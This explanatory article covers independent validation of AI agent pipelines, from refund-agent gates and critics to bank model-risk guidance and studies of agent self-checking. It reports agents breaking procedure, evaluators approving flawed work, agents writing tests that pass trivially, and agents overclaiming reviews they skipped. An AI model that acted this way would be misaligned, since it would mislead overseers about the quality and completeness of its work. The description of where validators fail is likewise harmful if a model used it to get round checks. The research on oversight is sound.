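# Independent validation in AI pipelines: separating the checker from the agent that does the work

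## What a separate validator is and why one might help

Independent validation is a check on a piece of work by someone or something other than its maker. Banks apply it to their financial models and software teams to their code. Agents have made it a practical question for AI systems. An agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by calling tools (such as a database search, an email or a payment), reading the results and choosing the next step. An AI pipeline is a sequence of such steps that ends in an action or a delivered result. Its builders must decide whether to let the agent judge its own work or give that job to a separate program, model or person.

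Refund approval is a convenient example, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists it as typical work for an agent because it involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a small support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the order is eligible. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount, or escalates the case if the customer is not eligible, and replies to the customer. In its reply, it must state only what its records support. Mohammadi deliberately made the payment tool permissive, as real payment software is. An agent can skip half the procedure and still issue a refund, because the tool checks only that the order exists, has not been refunded before and cost at least the amount requested.

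### Where a validator can sit

The refund agent is the actor, the AI system that carries out the task. A validator is a program, model or person that judges the actor's work or proposed action.

A validator can check a payment before it runs. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer who asks for a refund to a Mastercard on an order paid for with a gift card. When the agent proposes the refund, a program compares the destination with the order's recorded payment history, finds no match, blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent explains the rule, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the agent resubmits the same return with the new destination, which passes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places the decisive checkpoint before any purchase, cancellation, refund or other irreversible change. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* contains a practical reason to put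 the check next to the payment tool. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so neither would cover a refund issued by an agent in the middle.

A validator can also check the message to the customer before it goes out. By then the money has moved, but some errors exist only in the message, so no check on the payment would find them. One of the faults Mohammadi planted is a promise that a courier will collect the item tomorrow, when nobody has booked a courier.

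The validator can instead check a sample of the work after it is done. A reviewer who reads fifty of last week's thousand refunds is too late to stop any of them, but learns with little effort how often the actor makes mistakes and what kind they are.

A self-check is a check that the actor makes on its own work, in the same session. A critic is a validator that returns problems for the actor to fix and does not edit the work. A gate is a validator whose verdict can stop an action or a delivery. A validator can be both a critic and a gate. The program in *LedgerAgent* is a gate because it blocks the refund, but it also returns a reason that the agent can use to fix the problem.

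Gates can often refer an action to a person instead of allowing or denying it. OpenAI's guide recommends this for large refunds until there is more confidence in the agent. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) reports a simulation of 200 refund requests in which the agent proposed 847 actions. The gate allowed 423, denied 312 and sent 112 to a person for approval, so it interrupted about half of them. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the denied actions. The counts don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

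### Following the rules and getting it right

Suppose a customer returns a €120 jacket from an order that also contained a €40 scarf. The agent verifies the customer, finds the order, confirms that the return is within the permitted period, stays under its spending limit and sends the refund to the original card. But it refunds €40 instead of €120 because it matched the return to the scarf. If the shop's written rules cover only identity, dates, limits and payment method, the agent has followed all of them and still refunded the wrong amount.

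Now suppose another agent refunds the full €120 for the jacket to the right person without checking who was asking. The outcome is correct, but the agent skipped an identity check that the shop required, and the next person to ask may be a thief.

Compliance review checks whether the work or action meets stated rules, procedures and permissions, so it would catch the missing identity check. Quality review checks whether the work is correct and achieves its purpose, including matters that no rule mentions, so it would catch the €40 refund. Which errors compliance review can catch depends on what the rules cover. Mohammadi's procedure requires the agent to refund exactly the authorised amount, so a simple program can catch a refund that differs from that amount. If the authorised amount is itself wrong, catching the error still requires quality review.

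The two kinds of review often disagree. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by three models that had been scored as successes on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of these runs contained at least one violation, such as a disallowed action or a false statement to the customer about policy. One of the models also made arithmetic errors when calculating refunds. A language model made these judgements, and the researchers confirmed about 95% of the 131 flagged airline cases after reading them all. Their method counts a trivial breach the same as a serious one, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean serious failures. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke some procedure despite a perfect score on a related benchmark.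 One very common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the outcome.

### Four things to separate

"Independent" can mean several things, and a builder can choose them one at a time.

*Context* is the text a model can see as it works: instructions, conversation, tool results, and its own earlier reasoning. A validator with a fresh context starts in a new session and does not see the conversation that produced the work unless someone supplies it. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe such a grader at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The grader uses the same model and tools as the writer whose document it checks, and differs only in having a new session and a written list of criteria.

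In *model* separation, a different model does the checking, perhaps one that another company trained on other data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this makes the two models' errors less alike but supplies no standard of correctness. A second model that reads only the actor's summary of the refund policy will tend to pass any misreading in the summary, regardless of who trained the model.

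*Information* is what the validator can inspect. Mohammadi had one model check the same refund runs in two ways. It read either only the request and the final reply, or every step, with an instruction to check each. Four of the planted faults, including a refund made without the eligibility check, leave the reply unchanged word for word. With the reply alone, the model flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the fault. It flagged the matching faultless runs exactly as often and could not have told them apart, because the text was identical. With the steps in view, it flagged all 200 such faults and none of 100 clean runs. Part of the gain came from the changed instruction, but in a follow-up test that varied view and instruction separately, no instruction made up for the missing steps.

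More information does not always help a validator, though. For sensitive actions in security work, OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. The grader described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) has its own context so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. Both approaches are consistent with Mohammadi's result if we distinguish the record of what happened, which a validator needs, from the actor's argument that its work is correct, which the validator may do better without. For the refund agent, the record would include the order, the policy and the payment log, drawn from the shop's own systems.

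*Authority* is the power to stop the work. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) treat it as separate from the requirement that the verdict come from a component other than the one that did the work. They count a verdict as binding when ordinary program logic enforces it and the agent cannot set it aside as advice. They reserve the word "gate" for checks written as program logic, and call a model that checks a "judge". If the refund agent may ignore a reviewer's comments, the reviewer is independent but has no authority, however good the comments are. An enforced limit of €200 per refund does have authority, even though it is a crude check.

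### The argument for separation

Suppose a policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the actor reads it as 30 days from purchase and refuses a valid refund. If the actor is asked to check its decision, the same model rereads the same policy text with its own conclusion already in the context, so it will probably repeat the misreading. It might well catch a mistyped digit, since a second look is a fresh chance to get the digit right. The errors that survive a self-check are therefore disproportionately those whose cause also affects the check, and a separate validator helps to the extent that it doesn't share that cause.

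Afoud and Wu argue that a judge running on the same model as the actor shares the actor's blind spots and is least reliable where the actor is least reliable. Their pilot study cannot establish this, because it covered 47 runs on five questions and no agent gave a confident wrong answer that a judge could have missed.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, as when a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The researchers estimate that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have caught 70 of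 the 95 failures. The estimate comes from a language model that read the transcripts, and no runs were repeated to test it. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often the same judge would have objected to good work.

The actor may also lean towards approving its own work. An engineer at Anthropic who built long-running coding and design agents found that they tended to praise their output confidently, even when a human would call it plainly mediocre. This was worst in design, where no test can settle whether the output is good. This is a practitioner's observation without counts. It is still useful to distinguish this leniency from shared causes of error, because stricter instructions or a fresh context might reduce leniency but won't supply a fact that the model never had.

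### The argument against

A validator adds expense and time. In the same engineer's comparison, a set-up with planning, building and evaluating agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. It produced a working tool for making video games, while the single agent's version did not work. Part of the extra cost came from the planner and the longer build rather than from validation. With a newer, stronger model, the engineer found the evaluator was needless overhead on tasks the model already handled reliably, but still useful on tasks at the edge of its abilities.

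A separate validator can also raise false alarms. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 33 of 100 faultless refund runs, and a smaller model that checked every step flagged all 100. If one run in twenty were faulty, only about 9 in every 100 flags from the reply-only judge would point to a real fault. Someone would have to review the other 91, or the agent would have to try to fix work that was already correct.

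Starting fresh frees a validator from the actor's reasoning, but it can also deprive the validator of information it needs. For example, a customer may have said early in the chat that the parcel arrived broken, which changes what the shop owes. A validator that sees only the order and the proposed sum will object to a correct refund. Nowicki and Bhat also report that unless the criteria spell out what to ignore, the grader gets distracted by minor style issues and problems that were there before the writer began.

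A separate validator may still have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. The Anthropic engineer watched an evaluating agent find real faults, then reason that they were minor and approve the work. It took several rounds of correction to make the evaluator strict enough to be useful. The engineer therefore claims only that a standalone evaluator is easier to make sceptical than an actor is to make self-critical. Repeating a weak check does not fix it either. Mohammadi ran the step-reading judge three times on each case and took the majority vote, at three times the cost. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them none of the three runs had raised an objection.

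One alternative to a separate validator is to keep a single agent and change the evidence it checks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, gives the example of coding agents that write a web page and then inspect a screenshot of it. The agent still checks its own work, but it looks at a picture instead of rereading its code. Meiklejohn ranks this approach equal to a separate verifier that only rereads the text, and ranks both below a blocking gate that also changes the form of the evidence. This ranking is a judgement, but a sensible one, because a screenshot carries information that was not in the code.

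### How much a second check adds

Whether a separate validator is worth using depends on a few rates. The detection rate of a check is the share of wrong results it flags. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results it passes, which equals one minus the detection rate if the check always gives a verdict. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct results it flags. The added detection rate is the share of errors missed by the actor's self-check that a second check catches.

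Take 1,000 refund decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and a self-check that catches 60% of the errors. It finds 120 and leaves 80. The table compares two possible second checks, each with a false alarm rate of 5% on the 800 correct decisions. (For simplicity the self-check itself raises no false alarms.)

| | Errors unrelated to the self-check's | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Added detection rate | 60% | 20% |
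| Errors caught, of the 80 missed | 48 | 16 |
| Errors still left | 32 | 64 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 55% | 29% |

If reviewing each flag takes €5 of a person's time, the check with unrelated errors costs about €9 in review per error found, and the one with shared blind spots costs €17.50. These figures exclude the cost of running the validator.

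The ordinary detection rate can hide this difference. Suppose both validators judge all 200 wrong decisions, including the 120 that the self-check already found. The validator with unrelated errors catches 60% of each group, which is 72 of the 120 that the self-check found and 48 of the 80 it missed. The validator with shared blind spots might catch 104 of the first group and 16 of the second. Both catch 120 errors in total, a detection rate of 60%, but the first catches three times as many of the errors that the self-check missed.

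Mohammadi's counts can be used to do the same calculation for two real checks in sequence. A program with eight fixed rules missed 100 of 300 planted faults, and the step-reading model caught 59 of those 100. With the order reversed, the model misses 43 faults and the rules catch only 2 of them. The remaining 41 were all invented promises in the reply, which neither check could reliably detect. The added detection rate therefore depends on both checks and on the mix of errors, so a builder cannot calculate it from one validator's results alone.

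A validator's value also depends on how good the actor already is. If 20 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the self-check would leave 8 errors, and the better of the two validators would catch about 5 of them while flagging 49 correct decisions. The figures to ask for when deciding whether to add a validator are its added detection rate and its false alarm rate on correct work. To measure both, a team can run the self-check on cases with known answers, keep the errors it passes, and give those to the validator mixed with correct results.

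## Bank model validation: the rule that builders should not approve their own models

Banks had to decide who should check automated judgements long before they had AI agents. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what their investments are worth and how much capital to hold against losses. A loan-default model, for example, uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will stop paying within a year. If its estimates are too low, the bank can make thousands of bad loans before anyone notices.

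In April 2011 two federal supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked banks to have people other than the builders check their models. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, stayed in force for 15 years. It expanded the OCC's 2000 advice on validation to cover how banks build, use and govern models. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, with too little independent challenge. The supervisors cited only their own and the industry's experience over the preceding years.

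### Who may validate a model

Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model were generally supposed to have no responsibility for building or using it and no stake in the verdict. The supervisors excluded users, even though a lending department suffers if its model is bad, because they had noticed that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on the volume of lending has more reason to protest when the model rejects good customers than when it approves bad ones.

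Developers and users could still do some of the validation work if they were best placed to do it, as long as an independent party critically reviewed that work and added its own checks. For example, the developer of the loan model might test it on loans held back when building it, and the validator might then add a test on loans from a recession.

The supervisors called their aim "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to act on them. In 2011 they wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Influence included formal authority for a bank's control staff to restrict a model's use. A bank was not to use a model with significant defects, except under very tight limits, until it had resolved them. As a practical sign of influence, the supervisors suggested a record of cases in which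 the bank had changed a model because of what validation found.

Bank validators test whether a model is good enough to use on thousands of loans, and within what limits, rather than reviewing each loan decision. The builder of a refund agent could similarly test the agent on a set of cases before release and at intervals afterwards. This spreads the work of validation over all the decisions that follow.

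### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the old version's title, says the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The old guidance may have had more force than its label suggested. According to the American Banker piece, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule.

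The agencies kept effective challenge and now describe it as the work of people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. A weakness in any of these can defeat the review. If the default records behind a loan model are incomplete, a senior manager from another department may lack the expertise to see the gap. A colleague of the developer may see it but keep quiet because both will get a bonus if the model launches on time. An outside consultant may report it but lack the standing to make the bank respond.

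Validation has three components. The first, an assessment of *conceptual soundness*, examines the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. Suppose the developer of the loan-default model used only loans from years of falling unemployment. The model may fit those loans well, but the data don't show what happens when many borrowers lose their jobs at once. A validator who examines the choice of data can object before the bank uses the model.

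*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. Suppose 320 default. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so an excess of 120 would be almost impossible by chance. But a recession raises every borrower's risk at once, so the validator has to find out whether the model misjudged these borrowers or the economy was worse than the model assumed. A model can also rank borrowers correctly, with the riskiest defaulting most often, while underestimating everyone's risk. It would still help the bank decide whom to refuse, but not what interest rate to charge. In 2011 the supervisors recommended a range of tests because some are better at checking rankings and others at checking the accuracy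 of forecasts.

A one-year forecast takes a year to check, so the 2011 guidance also called for early-warning measures that start soon after a model goes into use. For the loan model, the bank could count missed payments in the first three months.

*Ongoing monitoring* looks for changes that could make a sound model unsuitable. Suppose the bank starts lending through a phone app, and the share of self-employed applicants rises from 5% to 30%. If the developer mainly used data on salaried borrowers, the validator can ask for new tests before the first defaults. SR 11-7 also called for banks to track overrides, cases where staff overruled a model. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model's results, the model probably needed revision. The builder of a refund agent could collect the same evidence by counting the decisions that staff reverse.

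Banks can also compare a model with a second model that makes the same estimate. The supervisors said in 2011 that agreement between the models is favourable evidence, but warned that it can give a false degree of comfort. For example, if the developers of two loan models used data from the same good years, both models may underestimate the same losses.

### Rigour or structure

In SR 26-2, the agencies put less emphasis on independence. They wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They dropped the general rule that validators should not be responsible for the model, the 2011 statement that incentives to challenge are stronger when the challengers are more separate from the developers, and the expectation of a review at least once a year. They still warn of conflicts of interest, such as misaligned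 incentives between the groups that develop and validate models.

The change is smaller than it may look, because the 2011 guidance already stated that independence is "not an end in itself". Supervisors were to judge it by actions and outcomes, and separate reporting lines were only one way to support it. But the 2011 guidance still treated separation as the norm and validation work by developers as an exception that needed extra review, while the agencies set no norm in 2026.

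There is a good case for the new approach. A department can be separate on the organisation chart and still approve everything it receives. Few people understand a complicated model, and some of its best critics may work near its developers. A fixed structure also costs the same whether the model prices every mortgage or forecasts demand for office supplies. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, describes the benefit as greater flexibility to vary the timing and scope of validation according to a model's risk.

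Rigour, however, is much harder to observe than structure. A supervisor can easily establish who pays a validator and who decides on promotions, but has to repeat part of the validator's work to learn whether it was thorough. Expertise doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since a skilled reviewer whose bonus depends on an early launch still has a reason to stop after the first few tests. The American Banker piece recalls that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit before both companies collapsed in accounting scandals, and argues that these arrangements were not designed to challenge anyone. These examples support both sides. The companies had the structure and it failed, but partly because the people in it were not independent enough to object.

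Neither version of the guidance includes data on how many errors independent validators find that developers had missed, or on how often validators object to sound models. The banking rule therefore reflects what experienced supervisors consider prudent, rather than a measured improvement in error detection. I read the arguments as suggesting that formal structure matters most where nobody can easily check the review itself. That reading would be wrong if banks with informal arrangements found just as many errors.

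Engineers of safety-critical software have put more weight on structure. NASA has run an independent verification and validation programme since 1993, following recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for such work, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and how, without needing approval from the developers' managers. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. This matters however expert the checkers are, because a project that is late or over budget can save money by checking less. An AI team faces the same temptation if it pays for its agent and its validator from one budget.

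### Who checks the validators

Banks also separate quality review from compliance review. Validators check whether the loan model predicts defaults well enough for its purpose. Internal audit, which reports its findings on models to the board, reviews whether the bank followed its own rules for validating and using models. Under the 2011 Federal Reserve and OCC guidance, auditors were to verify that validations happened on time, that the list of models was complete and that staff respected limits on use. If validators approved the loan model only for loans under $50,000, an auditor might find that a branch had been using it for business loans of $200,000.

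As with refunds, a model can pass one review and fail the other. An auditor who looked only at records would object to even an accurate model if the bank had never validated it. The objection would be reasonable, because without validation the bank had no good grounds for trusting the model when it began lending.

In practice the division is less strict, because auditors also assess the quality of the validation. In 2011 the supervisors asked auditors to evaluate the objectivity, competence and standing of the main validators, including whether those validators had the right incentives to report problems. Auditors were not to repeat the validation work, and any auditor who had performed validation was not to help assess the overall system. SR 26-2 keeps the main division but covers it in a few sentences, without the detailed list of checks.

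### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI or agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks are to use their existing risk management and governance to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default. It does not cover an agent that reads a loan application, uses that model and writes to the customer.

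The American Banker piece accepts that rules written for conventional statistical models fit language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed them without replacing them. It also points out that agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, whereas SR 11-7 dealt with individual models that each had a named owner and validator.

In its announcement of the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". The request was still only a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US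 bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In a separate request, the FDIC has sought comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, as FedScoop reported in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

By October, supervisors were asking banks how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions and how they would shut an agent down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

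On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, meant mainly for generative AI and agents. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes. The OCC suggests only that uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation. It bases the level of risk on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, not on how advanced it is, so a simple rule-following agent that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

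Conventional validation may not be enough for these systems, according to the summary in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Their outputs vary, they change often, and many depend on another company's model. A conventional loan-default model always returns the same estimate for the same application, so one test per case is enough. An agent may handle a case correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it fails on a particular case 10% of the time, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten independent runs have only a 65% chance of catching it. An update to the underlying model can make those results obsolete.

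The OCC also suggests that banks define an agent's permitted actions in testable terms. Activity outside those limits may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

When a person has to approve an agent's action, the OCC expects that person to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject it. This list is close to the conditions for effective challenge, and it usefully adds capacity. A reviewer with 400 payments to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be too little time to open the customer's file.

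## What agents miss when they check their own work

The banking guidance has no figures on how many of their own errors builders catch, but researchers have begun to measure this for AI agents.

### Checking with and without outside evidence

In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models could not reliably tell which of their answers were wrong, so they often replaced correct ones. Some earlier researchers had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review. When Huang and colleagues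 did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the model was never asked to review a correct answer. The results also depended on how the review request was worded. With one version, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

An agent with access to a computer can get evidence that it cannot get by rereading its work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent wrote a full proof and ran Coq, which rejected one line. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction and rewrote the step, and Coq accepted the corrected proof. The agent was still checking its own work, but the result came from a program that did not share its mistake.

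Agents seem to depend heavily on visible signs of failure, such as failing tests and error messages. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed that mistake in only about one run in seven. On software repair tasks, agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests and error messages pointed them to the problem. On more varied tasks in a command-line terminal, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback, which is plausible, although the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

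### How to measure a self-check

Luo and colleagues graded the work twice, once before the agent checked it and once at the end. With only a final grade, they could not have told whether a correct result had been correct from the start or had been repaired.

They tested ten models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a test suite and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains. All ten models used the same harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. This harness, Terminus 2, gives the model a terminal and does not tell it to check its work. With three runs per task, the researchers had 2,669 usable runs, which they analysed in four steps:

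1. Three language models read the record of each run, without the final grade, and marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution that it could have submitted. The researchers took the majority view.
2. The same three models read what the agent did next, up to its first repair. They recorded whether the agent looked for evidence that the solution worked, and whether that evidence showed an error, showed none or was unusable.
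3. The researchers started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point and ran the official tests there. The agent never saw this grade. The replay produced a valid grade in 98% of attempts.
4. They compared this grade with the outcome of the agent's own check, and then with the grade of the final result.

Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases, but on average the checks detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. Agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. Of the solutions that passed the self-check, only 51.5% were correct.

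### What a passed self-check is worth

The table applies the ten agents' average rates to an example set of 100 first solutions, of which 32 are correct, close to the average. The counts are approximate because they are reconstructed from averages.

| | Self-check shows an error | Self-check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| Correct solutions | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

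Of the 100 solutions, 32 were correct. Of the 55 that passed, 29 were correct, so a pass raises the chance that a solution is correct from about a third to about a half. Reported errors are much more reliable, since 42 of the 45 were real.

How much to trust an agent's approval of its own work depends on how often that work is correct, as the figures for individual models show.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final result correct |
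|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, detected a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did. But the solutions it approved were much less likely to be correct, because most of its solutions were wrong and it approved many of them despite checking fairly well. GPT-5.5 may have detected a smaller share because it made fewer obvious errors, leaving errors that were harder to find.

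*FeatureArc* (2026), a study of coding agents that add features to a program in stages, reports a similar figure. When an agent's last self-test passed, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. The study also compared attempts at the same stage of the same task where some final self-tests had passed and others had failed. The work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time after a passed self-test and 47.9% after a failed one, so the self-test result provided almost no information once the task was held constant. The checks that Luo and colleagues studied may therefore partly reflect which tasks are hard, rather than which attempts are wrong. However, the two studies are not directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues used the agent's first round of checks and *FeatureArc* used its last test.

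There are several reasons not to treat 51.5% as a general constant. The three labelling models counted even a narrow successful check as a pass if nothing else showed an error, so an agent could pass its solution just by confirming that a file existed. The labels also contain errors. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, the models were right 77% to 87% of the time. Across the 2,641 runs that all three labelled, they agreed on the exact point of the first complete solution in only 74%.

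The harness may also matter. In *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, switching the same model from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points, although a larger budget per task closed the gap. Detection and repair rates might also vary with the harness, but Luo and colleagues tried only one.

Even the official tests can be wrong. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for version 2.1 list corrections to 28 of the previous version's 89 tasks, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another. Any similar fault that remains could make a correct solution fail.

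### Detecting an error and repairing it

In the example of 100 solutions, agents detect 42 errors and repair about 21 of them. They cannot fix the other 21 or so, and their first check misses another 26. A separate validator might find some of the missed errors, but detecting the unfixed ones again adds nothing. For those, the pipeline needs a more capable model to make the repair, or a rule that stops delivery and refers the problem to a person.

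*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) covers 300 failed attempts by coding agents. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in grading was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own test output. A simple program that read this output and refused delivery while a test was failing would have stopped these attempts without a second model's judgement. It would also have blocked some correct work, since tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

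A repair can also fail because the agent changes its next action but keeps the false belief that caused the error. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the 95 failed runs they studied. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the error. Because the sample included only failures, it can show how repairs fail but not how often.

Self-checking is still well worth having. In the study by Luo and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 31.9% for the agents' first complete solution to 57.3% for their final result. All ten agents improved, by 14.6 to 36.5 points. The gain includes everything the agents did after their first complete solution, so checking may not account for all of it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall after self-checking, but it rises substantially now that agents can run their work and observe the result.

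Some of that gain comes from fixing errors that the first check missed. Of every 100 first solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 59 were wrong. Its first check detected 29 of these, and the agent repaired 20. Its final accuracy, however, was almost 37 percentage points higher than its initial accuracy. Most of the other 17 points must come from wrong solutions that the first check missed and the agent fixed later. A team that wants to measure how many more errors a separate validator detects should therefore give it the agent's final result. If the validator sees the first complete solution instead, it will be credited with catching errors that the agent would have fixed anyway.

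Agents that repaired more of their detected errors also had much higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. This doesn't show that repair skill alone caused the higher accuracy, because stronger models do better at everything and each successful repair counts towards the final score.

In a training experiment, Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce a complete solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the weaker model on the stronger one's part of the run. This raised the final accuracy of three Qwen models by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On average, the accuracy of their first solutions rose by 5.5 points, and the gain they made after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, perhaps because those runs didn't include corrections of the kind of mistakes the weaker model makes.

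### Why an agent's own tests miss errors

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 submissions in which agents wrote physics simulations that failed an independent evaluation. In one, the agent had to calculate how an elastic object moves. It wrote a test that accepted any error below a certain size, but set that limit larger than the expected movement, so a program that returned zero everywhere would have passed. The agent's tests passed, but its program failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

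Rerunning the agent's test would only produce another pass, because the test is based on the agent's mistaken idea of a correct result. The cause was simpler in 15 of the 249 submissions, where the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version without testing it again. A harness can prevent this by requiring a new test run after the last change.

Agents also test their work against their own reading of the instructions. In *FeatureArc*, 228 stages failed because the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code. About 61% of these failures came from a mismatch such as a missing function or the wrong type of input. If an agent gives a function the wrong name and uses that name in its own test, the test will pass. Even a strict agent would miss this error, though leniency towards its own work may make matters worse.

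Existing tests help only if they cover the new requirement. In 184 of the 300 failed attempts in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. In 93 of those 184, that run used the project's own test suite, which the agent may not have written, and the suite still did not expose the error. A separate critic that only reran the same suite would miss these errors too.

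### Claims about checks that did not happen

Besides checking their work weakly, agents may skip part of a review and leave the user to believe that it was complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a final check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files in each task fitted within every model's context, so lack of space could not explain any skipped files. The researchers compared each agent's report with the record of what it had opened.

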